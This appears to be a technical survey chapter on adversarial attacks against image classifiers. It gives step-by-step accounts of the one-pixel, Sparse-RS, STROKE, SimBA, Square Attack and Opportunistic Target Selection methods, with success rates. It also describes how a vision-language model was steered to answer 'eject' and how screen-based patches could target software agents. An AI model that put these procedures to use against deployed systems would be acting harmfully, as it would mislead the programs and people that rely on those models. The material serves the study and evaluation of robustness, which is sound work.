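"Go" was ahead of "stop" by step 8. The gap changed mostly because "stop" lost about 7.6 logits between steps 4 and 20, while "go" gained 1.9. "Go" fell slightly in the last four steps, but the loss still improved because "stop" fell further. No third token overtook both, and the model answered "go".

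The attacker can choose an answer that the designers never had in mind. When NVIDIA replaced "go" with "eject" in the loss, the model answered "eject" about the traffic light. A conventional classifier with two classes, "stop" and "go", could only have confused one with the other. A program that acts on the model's answer therefore needs a safe response to unexpected answers.

These attacks changed pixels across the whole image. NVIDIA also tried restricting the search to a white square in the image, to imitate a sticker on a real object or an advertisement on a screen that a software agent is reading. The patches worked only when placed in exactly the right position, to the pixel, and changes in lighting or camera noise could also defeat them. NVIDIA therefore considers them unlikely to succeed as physical stickers. An attacker can make the patches more reliable by randomly shifting, rotating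 and brightening the image during the search, so that the patch has to work under many conditions.

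## The one-pixel attack: evolution guided by a class probability

An attacker who receives only the scores has no gradient to follow, but can try many changes and build on the ones that work best. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017; final journal version 2019) does this while changing only one pixel, which can take any colour. The change has an L0 norm of 1, and its size under other norms is not limited. The pixel's colour values moved by 123 to 158 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

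### How the search works

Differential evolution is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random, with positions spread evenly over the image and colour values from a normal distribution around 128.
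2. For each candidate, the parent, combine three randomly chosen members of the population into a child.
3. Apply the child's pixel to the original image, query the classifier and compute the child's fitness from the scores.
4. Replace the parent with the child if the child's fitness is higher. Otherwise keep the parent.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 100 generations.

In standard differential evolution, the formula for step 2 is

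child = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3)

where x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3 are the three chosen members and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets. If the three members have horizontal positions 10, 20 and 14, the difference puts the child at 13, close to the first member, whereas the sum puts it at 27. With the sum, the average child would have coordinates twice as large as the population's average, and many children would fall outside the image. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, print it again but explain the term as the difference between two individuals.

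The difference also sets the step size, so steps are large while the candidates are far apart and shrink as the population gathers in one place. Because each child competes only with its own parent, a mediocre candidate in a distant corner of the image survives until its child beats it, which keeps the search from converging too early.

A full run takes about 40,000 queries. Runs averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so trying every pixel in each of the eight most extreme colours would take 8,192 queries. One such sweep would cover every target class, because each query returns the scores for all classes, but it would miss the intermediate colours that the evolutionary search can reach.

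### A fitness for each goal

For a targeted attack, the fitness is p_t, the probability of the target class. On the first set of CIFAR-10 images, the search stops once p_t exceeds 0.50, because no other class can then have a higher probability. For the untargeted attack on ImageNet, the search lowers p_y, the probability of the true class, and stops when it falls below 0.05. Su and colleagues then check whether another class ranks higher. This check is necessary because, with 1,000 classes, the true class can still rank first with a probability below 0.05. The stopping rule can also waste queries, since the search continues after the label changes if p_y is still above 0.05.

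Carlini and Wagner's gradient searches worked poorly when guided by probabilities, which hardly change near the original image. Differential evolution avoids this problem because it only picks whichever of two candidates has the better score, however small the difference.

### Nine targeted runs per image on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three networks: AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. They first used a test set from the competition site Kaggle with 300,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of which are rotated, clipped or blurred. For each network, they took 500 of these images and ran nine targeted attacks on each, one for every wrong class. They ran no separate untargeted attacks, but counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked, since any targeted success is also an untargeted one.

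They then attacked images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only those that the network classified correctly. They ran targeted attacks on 300 images and separate untargeted attacks on 500.

| Network | Kaggle: given target | Kaggle: any of nine | Original: given target | Original: any of nine | Original: direct untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% | 3.56% | 22.67% | 22.60% |
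| NiN | 23.15% | 72.85% | 4.93% | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 6.00% | 30.33% | 31.40% |

Su and colleagues report that the attack could move a Kaggle image into an average of 1.9 other classes on AllConv, 2.3 on NiN and 1.7 on VGG16. Multiplying the targeted success rates by nine gives slightly lower averages of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5. The successes were concentrated on vulnerable images. If every image had the same 19.82% chance with each target on AllConv, at least one of the nine attacks would succeed on about 86% of images, well above the 68.71% observed. The attack could move one dog image into any of the other nine classes. Success also depended on the target, as cats were far easier to turn into dogs than into cars.

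Allowing three pixels instead of one on AllConv doubled the targeted success rate, to 40.57%, but raised the untargeted rate by only about a quarter, to 86.53%. The untargeted attack had less room to improve because one pixel was already enough for most of the images.

The average confidence in the wrong label on the Kaggle images was 79.40% for AllConv, 75.02% for NiN and 65.25% for VGG16. These figures are high partly because the search continued until the target class passed 50% probability. On the original images, the direct untargeted attack produced average confidences of 54% to 60%.

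Random one-pixel changes also fooled AllConv on 49.70% of the Kaggle images, NiN on 41.72% and VGG16 on 15.57%, so evolution raised the success rate by 19 percentage points on AllConv and 48 on VGG16. This comparison may not be fair. Su and colleagues describe 100 random changes per image, which would have given evolution far more attempts, but they also say that both methods had the same 80,000 evaluations.

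The success rates were much lower on the original images. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks classify these cleaner pictures more accurately and confidently, which makes them harder to attack. However, they also altered two of the networks slightly. To save time, they cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations, or about 15,000 queries. They justified this by saying that attacks on Kaggle images always succeeded early, yet their averages for AllConv and VGG16 were 16,000 and 20,000 queries. Some of the drop may therefore come from the weaker search.

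On the original images, one direct untargeted search did about as well as nine targeted ones. The gradient attacks of Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, usually found more adversarial examples when they ran one search per target. The untargeted and targeted one-pixel searches were tested on different samples of images, so the three-point gap on NiN may be chance, but running nine targeted searches clearly brought no large gain.

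### A wrong label with 23% confidence

For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet on 150 random images of 227 by 227 pixels. They kept the same search budget, although there were 50 times as many pixels to choose from. The attack changed the label of 16.04% of the images. With a sample this small, chance alone could move that figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

The average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%. With 1,000 classes, even the highest probability can be low. Suppose an attack lowers the true class to 4% and raises one wrong class to 23%. The other 998 classes share the remaining 73%, and the classifier picks that wrong class as long as none of them exceeds 23%. The fitness function rewards any drop in the true class's probability, so the search doesn't favor concentrating the lost probability in one wrong class.

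Su and colleagues go further and describe the resulting scores as almost uniform. They base this on an average confidence of 5.53%, which contradicts the 22.91% in their abstract and results table. The description doesn't fit the 22.91% figure, because the winning class would then have 229 times the score it would have if all classes scored equally.

In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues let the attack change five pixels and modified the fitness function to penalise large colour changes. This untargeted attack changed AlexNet's label on 31.87% of ImageNet validation images. On CIFAR-10, it shifted the colour values of the chosen pixels by only about 19 on average.

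### Later sparse attacks

These four networks date from 2012 to 2014. Later researchers also attacked newer networks, usually with a higher limit on the number of changed pixels and far fewer queries. Attacks that change a small part of the image, by any amount, are called sparse attacks.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, replaced the population with a single candidate. Their attack starts with k random pixels in extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other pixels and keeps the new set if the objective improves, and it swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. The objective is the logit margin for untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy of the target class for targeted ones. On ImageNet, with targets drawn at random, the success rates and average numbers of queries were:

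| Goal | Pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 50 | 97.6%, 737 queries | 94.6%, 1,176 queries |
| Untargeted | 150 | 100%, 171 queries | 100%, 359 queries |
| Targeted | 150 | 98.2%, 9,895 queries | 95.6%, 14,470 queries |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of each image. With 150 pixels, targeted and untargeted attacks have similar success rates, but the targeted attack needs 58 times as many queries on VGG-16 and 40 times as many on ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues allowed targeted attacks 100,000 queries and untargeted ones 10,000. With a lower limit for targeted attacks, much of this difference would have appeared as failed attacks instead of extra queries.

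Sparse-RS even beat attacks with full access to the model. When allowed to change 50 pixels, it left ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8% of all test images, including those the network already misclassified, compared with 81.2% for a version of PGD adapted to sparse changes. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's poor results to the all-or-nothing choice of which pixels to change, since gradient methods work by taking small steps in many directions at once.

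Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, returned to evolving a population, but of only two candidates. Their attack first looks for any adversarial example, then for one with a smaller change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing at most 24 pixels and using at most 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 91.5% of images in untargeted attacks and 86.5% in targeted ones. On a network trained on adversarial examples, the rates were 84.4% and 44.2%. The paper's captions assign some of these figures differently, but that would contradict the text, where Williams and Li report that adversarial training protects mainly against targeted attacks.

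*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) introduced a sparse attack that uses Bayesian methods to learn which pixels to change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks.

### STROKE and its comparisons

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same two objectives as the one-pixel attack, lowering p_y for an untargeted attack and raising p_t for a targeted one. Its attack paints strokes, which are thin rotated rectangles, on the image instead of changing single pixels. It tries 25 random strokes, keeps the best one and repeats until the strokes cover enough of the image. It then removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements and keeps any that improve the objective.

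The nominal coverage is 1% or 2% of the image, about 500 or 1,000 pixels, which is far more than Sparse-RS changed. A single image can exceed this threshold because the attack stops adding strokes when the average coverage over the batch reaches it.

The table gives success rates on ImageNet at the 2% setting with up to 10,000 queries per image. IMPACT is an earlier attack that evolves several irregular patches.

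| Network | STROKE, untargeted | IMPACT, untargeted | STROKE, targeted | IMPACT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 43.0% | 57.8% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 48.2% |

Gupta and colleagues copied the IMPACT figures from the paper that introduced the attack instead of rerunning it under matched conditions. STROKE's large leads on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 in targeted attacks depend entirely on this comparison. Copied figures can differ considerably from rerun results. When Gupta and colleagues reran Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, on ViT-B/16 at the 2% setting, it needed 2,915 queries on average, compared with 1,524 in the copied results.

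One comparison used the same images and hardware for all three attacks. It tested untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images, IMPACT on 95.8% and Patch-RS on 92.4%. STROKE and IMPACT needed similar numbers of queries, 796 and 839, but STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image and IMPACT took 22.53. The attacks still controlled the covered area differently, so STROKE's speed advantage is more convincing than its small lead in success rate.

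STROKE's untargeted attack also succeeded on 98.4% to 99.8% of images against three newer networks, ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B. It succeeded every time against two networks trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image. PatchGuard, a defence designed for patches, held the success rate to 55.2%. When Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered images with a phone, the success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 99% to 46%.

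## SimBA and Square Attack: what each goal costs in queries

The one-pixel attack limits how many pixels change, but most score-based attacks limit the size of the change under the L2 or L-infinity norm and may alter the whole image. SimBA and Square Attack are two of the simplest. Each repeatedly makes a random change to a single candidate image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the objective improves. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes this rule as common. Both attacks have untargeted and targeted results, which show how many more queries a targeted attack needs when the attacker sees all the scores.

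### SimBA: add a direction or subtract it

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set of directions. A direction is a pattern of length 1 that the attacker can add to the image, and all the directions are at right angles to one another. With s as the step size, SimBA works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction q that the search has not used before.
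2. Add s·q to the current image and query the classifier. If the objective improves, keep the change and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise subtract s·q from the current image instead, query again, and keep that change if it improves the objective.
4. If neither helps, discard q. Continue until the attack reaches its goal or the limit.

SimBA has the same objectives as the one-pixel attack. An untargeted search lowers p_y, the probability of the true class, and a targeted search raises p_t, the probability of the target class. Each step takes one or two queries, and the average was 1.4 to 1.5.

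The right angles make it easy to calculate the size of the change. After T steps, the total change is

δ = a_1·q_1 + a_2·q_2 + … + a_T·q_T

where each a_i is s, −s or 0. In the squared length of δ, the product of any two different directions is zero, and each direction has length 1, so only the squares of the a_i remain:

|δ|² = a_1² + a_2² + … + a_T² ≤ T·s²

The L2 norm of the change is therefore at most s·√T. If the search kept n of its T steps, the norm is exactly s·√n, unless the program clips pixel values to the legal range. Because SimBA never reuses a direction, no later step can cancel an earlier one or push further the same way.

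The formula also implies that halving s allows four times as many kept steps for the same L2 norm. Guo and colleagues found that, on average, a step changes the probability of the true class almost in proportion to s. Each half-size step therefore achieves about half as much, but there are four times as many, so the total progress roughly doubles. This takes about four times as many queries.

### Single pixels or broad waves

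In the basic version of SimBA, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. It starts with the broadest eighth of these patterns and adds another thirty-second of the total whenever it has tried all the available ones.

On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that 98% of the broad waves they sampled lowered the probability of the true class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The typical drop was also larger for waves. The pixel version of SimBA makes sharp changes at scattered points, while SimBA-DCT spreads its changes over the whole picture.

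### SimBA on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They chose each target class at random and used a step size of 0.2 throughout.

| | SimBA, untargeted | SimBA, targeted | SimBA-DCT, untargeted | SimBA-DCT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean queries | 1,665 | 7,899 | 1,283 | 8,824 |
| Median queries | 944 | 7,038 | 582 | 4,854 |
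| Mean L2 change | 3.98 | 9.53 | 3.06 | 7.04 |
| Success rate | 98.6% | 100% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Iteration limit | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The paper gives the untargeted SimBA-DCT mean as 1,232 in its text but 1,283 in its table. The means exceed the medians because a few images need very many queries. This effect is strongest for targeted SimBA-DCT, which has a lower median than the pixel version but a higher mean. Searching with broad waves reaches the target class in fewer queries on most images but never reaches it on a few.

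Attacks that use confidence scores need far fewer queries than attacks that use only labels. Three label-only attacks in the same comparison averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries for the untargeted goal, and made larger changes to the images. Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA on the commercial service Google Cloud Vision.

A targeted SimBA attack uses 4.7 times as many queries as an untargeted one by the mean, and 7.5 times as many by the median. Both ratios understate the difference, because the targeted attack also made changes 2.4 times as large. SimBA has no fixed bound on the size of the change, so a longer search moves further from the original image. The targeted attack was also allowed three times as many iterations, which helps explain why it succeeded slightly more often.

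The norm formula gives a rough estimate of how many queries a targeted attack would need to stay as close to the original as the untargeted one. If every kept step makes progress in proportion to s, then n steps make progress in proportion to n·s, which equals |δ|·√n. To make the same progress with a change 2.4 times smaller, the attack needs about 5.7 times as many steps. It would then take about 45,000 queries, or 27 times the untargeted mean. This estimate assumes that late steps help as much as early ones.

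Average query counts can be misleading. In the same comparison, the QL attack, which estimates gradients from queries, needed an average of 28,174 queries for the untargeted goal but only 20,614 for the targeted one. On the untargeted goal, it also succeeded less often (85.4% against 98.7%) and made smaller changes to the input. A fair comparison of the two goals has to use the same perturbation bound for both.

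### Square Attack: random squares at the edge of the bound

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, does have a fixed bound on the size of the perturbation. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed separate versions for the L-infinity and L2 norms.

The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts each of the three colours by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random. It then repeats four steps:

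1. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and give every pixel in the square that shift from its original value.
4. Query the classifier and keep the new square only if the objective improves.

Every colour value therefore differs from the original by exactly ε, except where that change would put it outside the legal range. Goodfellow and colleagues' single gradient step also moves every value by ε, but it takes the sign of each change from the gradient, whereas Square Attack finds the signs by trial. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so Square Attack can correct its mistakes. Andriushchenko and colleagues give SimBA's inability to do this as one reason it is less efficient.

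The squares shrink during the search, starting at 5% of the image's area. With 10,000 queries available, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the side falls from 50 pixels to 3. The large squares make coarse changes quickly and the small ones refine them, much as a gradient method shortens its steps near the end. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) found little benefit from other schedules. Placing several squares at once mainly raised the number of queries.

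The shape matters more. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. Choosing the sign separately for every pixel in a square raised the average to 153. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies small square filters across the image. For a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete filter positions.

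The L2 version is more complicated because enlarging the change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere. At each step it picks two square windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed amount to strengthen the change in the other, which keeps the total change at the L2 bound.

Square Attack can also find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes, but they allowed L2 changes of up to 2. PGD with 100 random starts reduced robust accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. SimBA, which also uses no gradients, reduced it only to 87.6%.

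### The margin for one goal, cross-entropy for the other

For untargeted attacks, Square Attack lowers the untargeted margin in logits. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the targeted margin for targeted attacks and found that it wasted queries, especially on ImageNet. They lower the target's cross-entropy instead, which in terms of logits is

−log p_t = −z_t + log( exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K) )

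They suspect that the margin does worse because the strongest rival keeps changing. One square lowers the score of the current strongest rival, the next lowers the score of another class, and the second change may undo the first. As an invented example, suppose there are three classes, the target is "truck", and the search tries two changes in turn.

| | cat | dog | truck | Targeted margin | Cross-entropy for "truck" |
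|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.64 |
| After the first change | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 8.24 |
| After the second change | 9.6 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 8.34 |

The first change lowers "cat" by one point, but the margin improves by only 0.1 because "dog" is now the leading rival. The second change lowers "dog" by 0.2 and raises "cat" by 0.6. A search on the margin accepts the second change, although it undoes most of the first. A search on cross-entropy rejects it, because cross-entropy depends on every rival's score. With 999 rivals, such reversals have far more chances to occur.

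Carlini and Wagner found the margin loss slightly better than cross-entropy for targeted attacks, but they used gradients on MNIST, which has only ten classes. The best objective therefore depends on the goal, the search method and the number of classes.

### The two goals under the same bound

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on Inception-v3 with the same bounds, drawing the targets at random.

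| Bound | Goal | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.05 | Untargeted | 10,000 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | Targeted | 100,000 | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| L2, 5 | Untargeted | 10,000 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
| L2, 5 | Targeted | 60,000 | 66.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Under the L-infinity bound, the targeted attack needed 23 times as many queries on average as the untargeted attack, and its median was 119 times as high. The untargeted median is so low because the stripes and a few large squares are enough to change the label of many images. On another network, VGG-16, the untargeted median was 1 query, so the stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images. The bound of 0.05 allows visible changes. With a bound of 4/255, which keeps the changes too small for people to notice, the untargeted attack on Inception-v3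 still succeeded on 94.6% of images and took 1,013 queries on average.

Under the L2 bound, successful targeted attacks took 18 times as many queries on average as successful untargeted ones. The true difference is larger, because the average leaves out the third of targeted attacks that failed even with 60,000 queries. The L2 version also reached the target less often than other attacks did. Under the same bound, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 74.5% of images and Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, on 75.5%.

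SimBA-DCT needed an average of 651 queries for the untargeted goal and 30,576 for the targeted one, 47 times as many. Much of this gap comes from the step size, which Andriushchenko and colleagues set to 0.03 for the targeted attack and left at the default for the untargeted one. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the change reaches the L2 norm limit of 5 after 625 accepted steps, compared with about 27,800 for a step of 0.03. The untargeted search used fewer queries partly because it reached this limit early, and it failed on 35.5% of images.

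Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, measured the difference in success rates instead. They attacked ResNet-50 under an L-infinity bound of 8/255. SimBA succeeded on 43% of images when it only lowered the true class's probability, but on 14% when it raised the probability of a random target. For Square Attack with cross-entropy, the rates were 81% and 53%. The runs stopped at any wrong label, so the share of images that reached the chosen target was at most 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. The paper is mainly about choosing a better target during the attack.

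### Why a random target is harder with 1,000 classes

Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) point out in *You Only Query Once* that targeted attacks are considerably harder on networks with many classes. More classes give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed, but a targeted attack must still produce one particular class.

With more classes, a target class usually starts further behind the true class. If a ten-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.60, the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.40, an average of 0.044 each. A target with that average score is 2.6 logits behind the true class. With 1,000 classes and the same true-class probability, the average is 0.0004 and the gap is 7.3 logits. Most random targets start even further behind, because a few similar classes usually take most of the 0.40.

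Carlini and Wagner's L2 distances show the same pattern. Reaching a random target took 1.9 times as much change as reaching the easiest one on CIFAR-10, and three times as much on ImageNet. SimBA needed an average of 322 queries to reach a random target on CIFAR-10 and 7,899 on ImageNet. The number of classes can't explain all of that difference, because CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, so the search has far fewer directions to try.

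Some evidence suggests that extra classes make the untargeted goal easier. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that networks trained to distinguish more classes were more vulnerable on three image sets. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same with single-step gradient attacks. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) merged classes of CIFAR-10 before training. Going from ten classes to six helped little, but networks with four or two classes were much more robust. The first and third papers used image sets with at most ten classes, so their results may not extend to 1,000.

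### The best search method depends on the setting

SimBA and Square Attack are derivative-free methods, which use values of the objective but not its gradient. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner compared five such methods under L-infinity bounds in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020). They attacked ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, allowing 3,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet.

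The three best methods overall were Square Attack, the Parsimonious attack and an attack that uses BOBYQA, an older optimisation program. The Parsimonious attack starts with every value at −ε and switches blocks of pixels to +ε when that helps. BOBYQA fits a simple formula to the scores seen so far and moves to where the formula predicts the best result. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded within the stated number of queries.

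| Network | Bound | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack was usually best on undefended networks, but BOBYQA succeeded 1.42 times as often after 15,000 queries on the undefended ImageNet network with the smallest perturbation bound. Square Attack fell far behind on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, where it failed in 93% of targeted attacks while another method with the same query budget succeeded on a third of the images. Testing that network with Square Attack alone would therefore have overstated its robustness.

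The query limit affects the comparison too. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison on Inception-v3, which allowed 100,000 queries per image, Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack both reached the target on every image. Square Attack needed 4,584 queries on average and the Parsimonious attack needed 7,184. With a limit of 5,000, both would have failed on many of those images, and the Parsimonious attack would have failed on more than half, since its median was 5,116.

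Methods that perform similarly in untargeted attacks can also differ more in targeted ones. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) tested several evolution strategies, which improve candidates by random variation. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, CMA-ES did better than the simpler strategies. It uses earlier candidates to estimate which combinations of changes are worth trying. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) found a wider gap on ResNet-50, where CMA-ES reached the target more than ten times as often as two simpler strategies. One of these, the (1+1) strategy, tries one random change at a time and keeps it if it improves the result, as Square Attack does. Yet Square Attack needed fewer queries than CMA-ES on Inception-v3, 4,584 compared with 6,662. A simple acceptance rule can therefore work for targeted attacks if the random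 changes suit the network.

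## Opportunistic Target Selection: choosing the target during the attack

Aiming at a well-chosen class can make an attack faster, although aiming at a random one makes it much slower. This is useful to an attacker who would accept any wrong label but whose search only lowers the probability of the true class, as SimBA's does. In May 2026, Tariolle and Yger proposed Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), in which such an attacker takes a few untargeted steps, finds the most probable wrong class, and aims at that class for the rest of the attack.

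### Class drift

A search that lowers p_y accepts any change that takes probability away from the true class, whichever classes receive it. One step may raise the probability of "dog", the next may raise "fox", and a third may lower "dog" again. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift. The search can keep lowering p_y while barely getting closer to a wrong label. They expect the problem to be worst with many classes, because the lost probability can then spread across more of them.

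Change A to the cat photograph is a step of this kind. It lowers the confidence score for "cat" more than change B does, but it spreads the gain over all three rival classes and leaves "dog" well below "cat".

### From an untargeted search to a targeted one

OTS changes the objective and leaves the rest of the attack alone:

1. Run the attack untargeted for T iterations.
2. Let t be the wrong class with the highest score at that moment.
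3. Continue from the current image with a targeted objective for t. SimBA now raises p_t, and Square Attack with cross-entropy lowers −log p_t.
4. Stop at any wrong label, whether or not it is t, or when the iterations run out.

The goal stays untargeted, and the target t only guides the search. After step 2, t stays fixed. Tariolle and Yger argue that releasing it would bring back the extra work of exploring.

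The softmax formula shows why the runner-up makes a good target:

p_t = 1 / (1 + sum over all j ≠ t of exp(z_j − z_t))

While the true class is well ahead of every class other than t, the term exp(z_y − z_t) makes up most of the sum, so p_t depends almost entirely on the gap z_y − z_t. If t is the runner-up, that gap is the untargeted margin. Raising p_t is therefore nearly the same as lowering the margin, as long as t remains the runner-up and the third class is far behind. Tariolle and Yger therefore describe OTS as a stand-in for the margin in attacks that don't use one.

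### Results on five networks

Tariolle and Yger tested five ImageNet networks on 100 random images, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. They ran SimBA and Square Attack for up to 10,000 iterations and Bandits, which estimates gradients, for up to 5,000. They used cross-entropy loss for Square Attack instead of its usual margin loss, because the margin loss already tracks the runner-up class and would have hidden any effect of OTS.

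Each attack ran in three modes: untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target. The oracle mode first ran the untargeted attack, then started again with the wrong class it had reached as the target. No real attacker would do this, since the first run has already produced an adversarial example, but it gives a rough idea of how much a good target can help. The paper does not explain which target the oracle uses when the first run fails, as it did on more than half the images for SimBA on ResNet-50.

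The table gives success rates in percent. Square Attack uses cross-entropy.

| Attack and mode | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, untargeted | 43 | 46 | 77 | 84 | 85 |
| SimBA, OTS | 70 | 52 | 78 | 85 | 90 |
| SimBA, oracle | 70 | 51 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square Attack, OTS | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
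| Square Attack, oracle | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bandits, untargeted | 25 | 28 | 47 | 49 | 37 |
| Bandits, OTS | 24 | 24 | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| Bandits, oracle | 25 | 25 | 47 | 43 | 33 |

Most of the benefit of OTS was on ResNet-50. SimBA gained a net 40 successes over the five networks, 27 of them on ResNet-50. All 13 of Square Attack's additional successes were on ResNet-50, since it already fooled the other four networks on every image.

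Tariolle and Yger conclude that OTS helps most where the attack is hardest, but across individual runs, difficulty explained just 3.6% of the variation in how many iterations OTS saved. ViT-B/16 was almost as hard to attack with untargeted SimBA as ResNet-50, yet OTS gained only six points on it and the oracle only five.

The overall savings in iterations are also smaller than the 43% reduction on ResNet-50 that the abstract reports without naming the attack. Over all five networks, OTS reduced the average by 29.5% for Square Attack, from 1,076 iterations to 759, and by only 4.8% for SimBA, from 5,426 to 5,164. Bandits needed 3.7% more iterations with OTS. These averages count a failed run as using its full iteration limit, so turning a failure into a success lowers them even if the search is slow. With OTS, SimBA succeeded on eight more images in a hundred. If OTS left all the other runs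 unchanged, those eight took about 6,700 iterations each.

Tariolle and Yger used a single random seed and 100 images per network for the main results, so a difference of a few points could be chance, including the apparent loss for Bandits on VGG-16. The gain on ResNet-50 is better supported because they repeated that part with five seeds and a limit of 15,000 iterations, and OTS was significantly better for both SimBA and Square Attack every time. The paper is a preprint, accepted as a poster at the French machine-learning conference CAp, according to their project page. The results are good evidence that OTS helps these two attacks on ResNet-50, but we can't tell from one network how common such gains are.

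### Which part of the method helps

OTS explores, picks a class, and commits to it. Commitment alone does not help. When Tariolle and Yger fixed a random wrong class as the target on ResNet-50, the success rates were only 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack.

Exploring before choosing the target adds little. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images when it aimed at the original image's runner-up class from the start, and on 80% with the full method in the same test. Square Attack succeeded on 96% either way. These rates are higher than those in the main experiment, so they are comparable only with each other. Taking five untargeted steps first raised Square Attack's rate to 99%, but a difference of three images in a hundred may be due to chance.

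With SimBA on ResNet-50, OTS locked onto the original image's runner-up class in every run because SimBA's steps are so small. With Square Attack, whose random squares disturb the ranking more, OTS chose that class in 64% of runs. An attacker who has the scores for the original image can therefore pick a good target before starting. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack also take their targets from the ranking on the original image, but they try nine classes instead of one.

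The length of the exploration hardly matters either. Tariolle and Yger could not distinguish the results of switching after anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations. Their main experiments used a more complex rule, switching only once the same class had led for several accepted steps in a row (10 for SimBA, 8 for Square Attack). Varying this number from 2 to 15 changed the success rate by at most 2.1 points, so they now recommend simply switching after a fixed number of iterations.

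The locked class can differ from the one where the untargeted search would have ended. For SimBA and Square Attack, the two classes matched in only 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the network. OTS still did about as well as the oracle, so several of the leading classes seem to be good enough targets.

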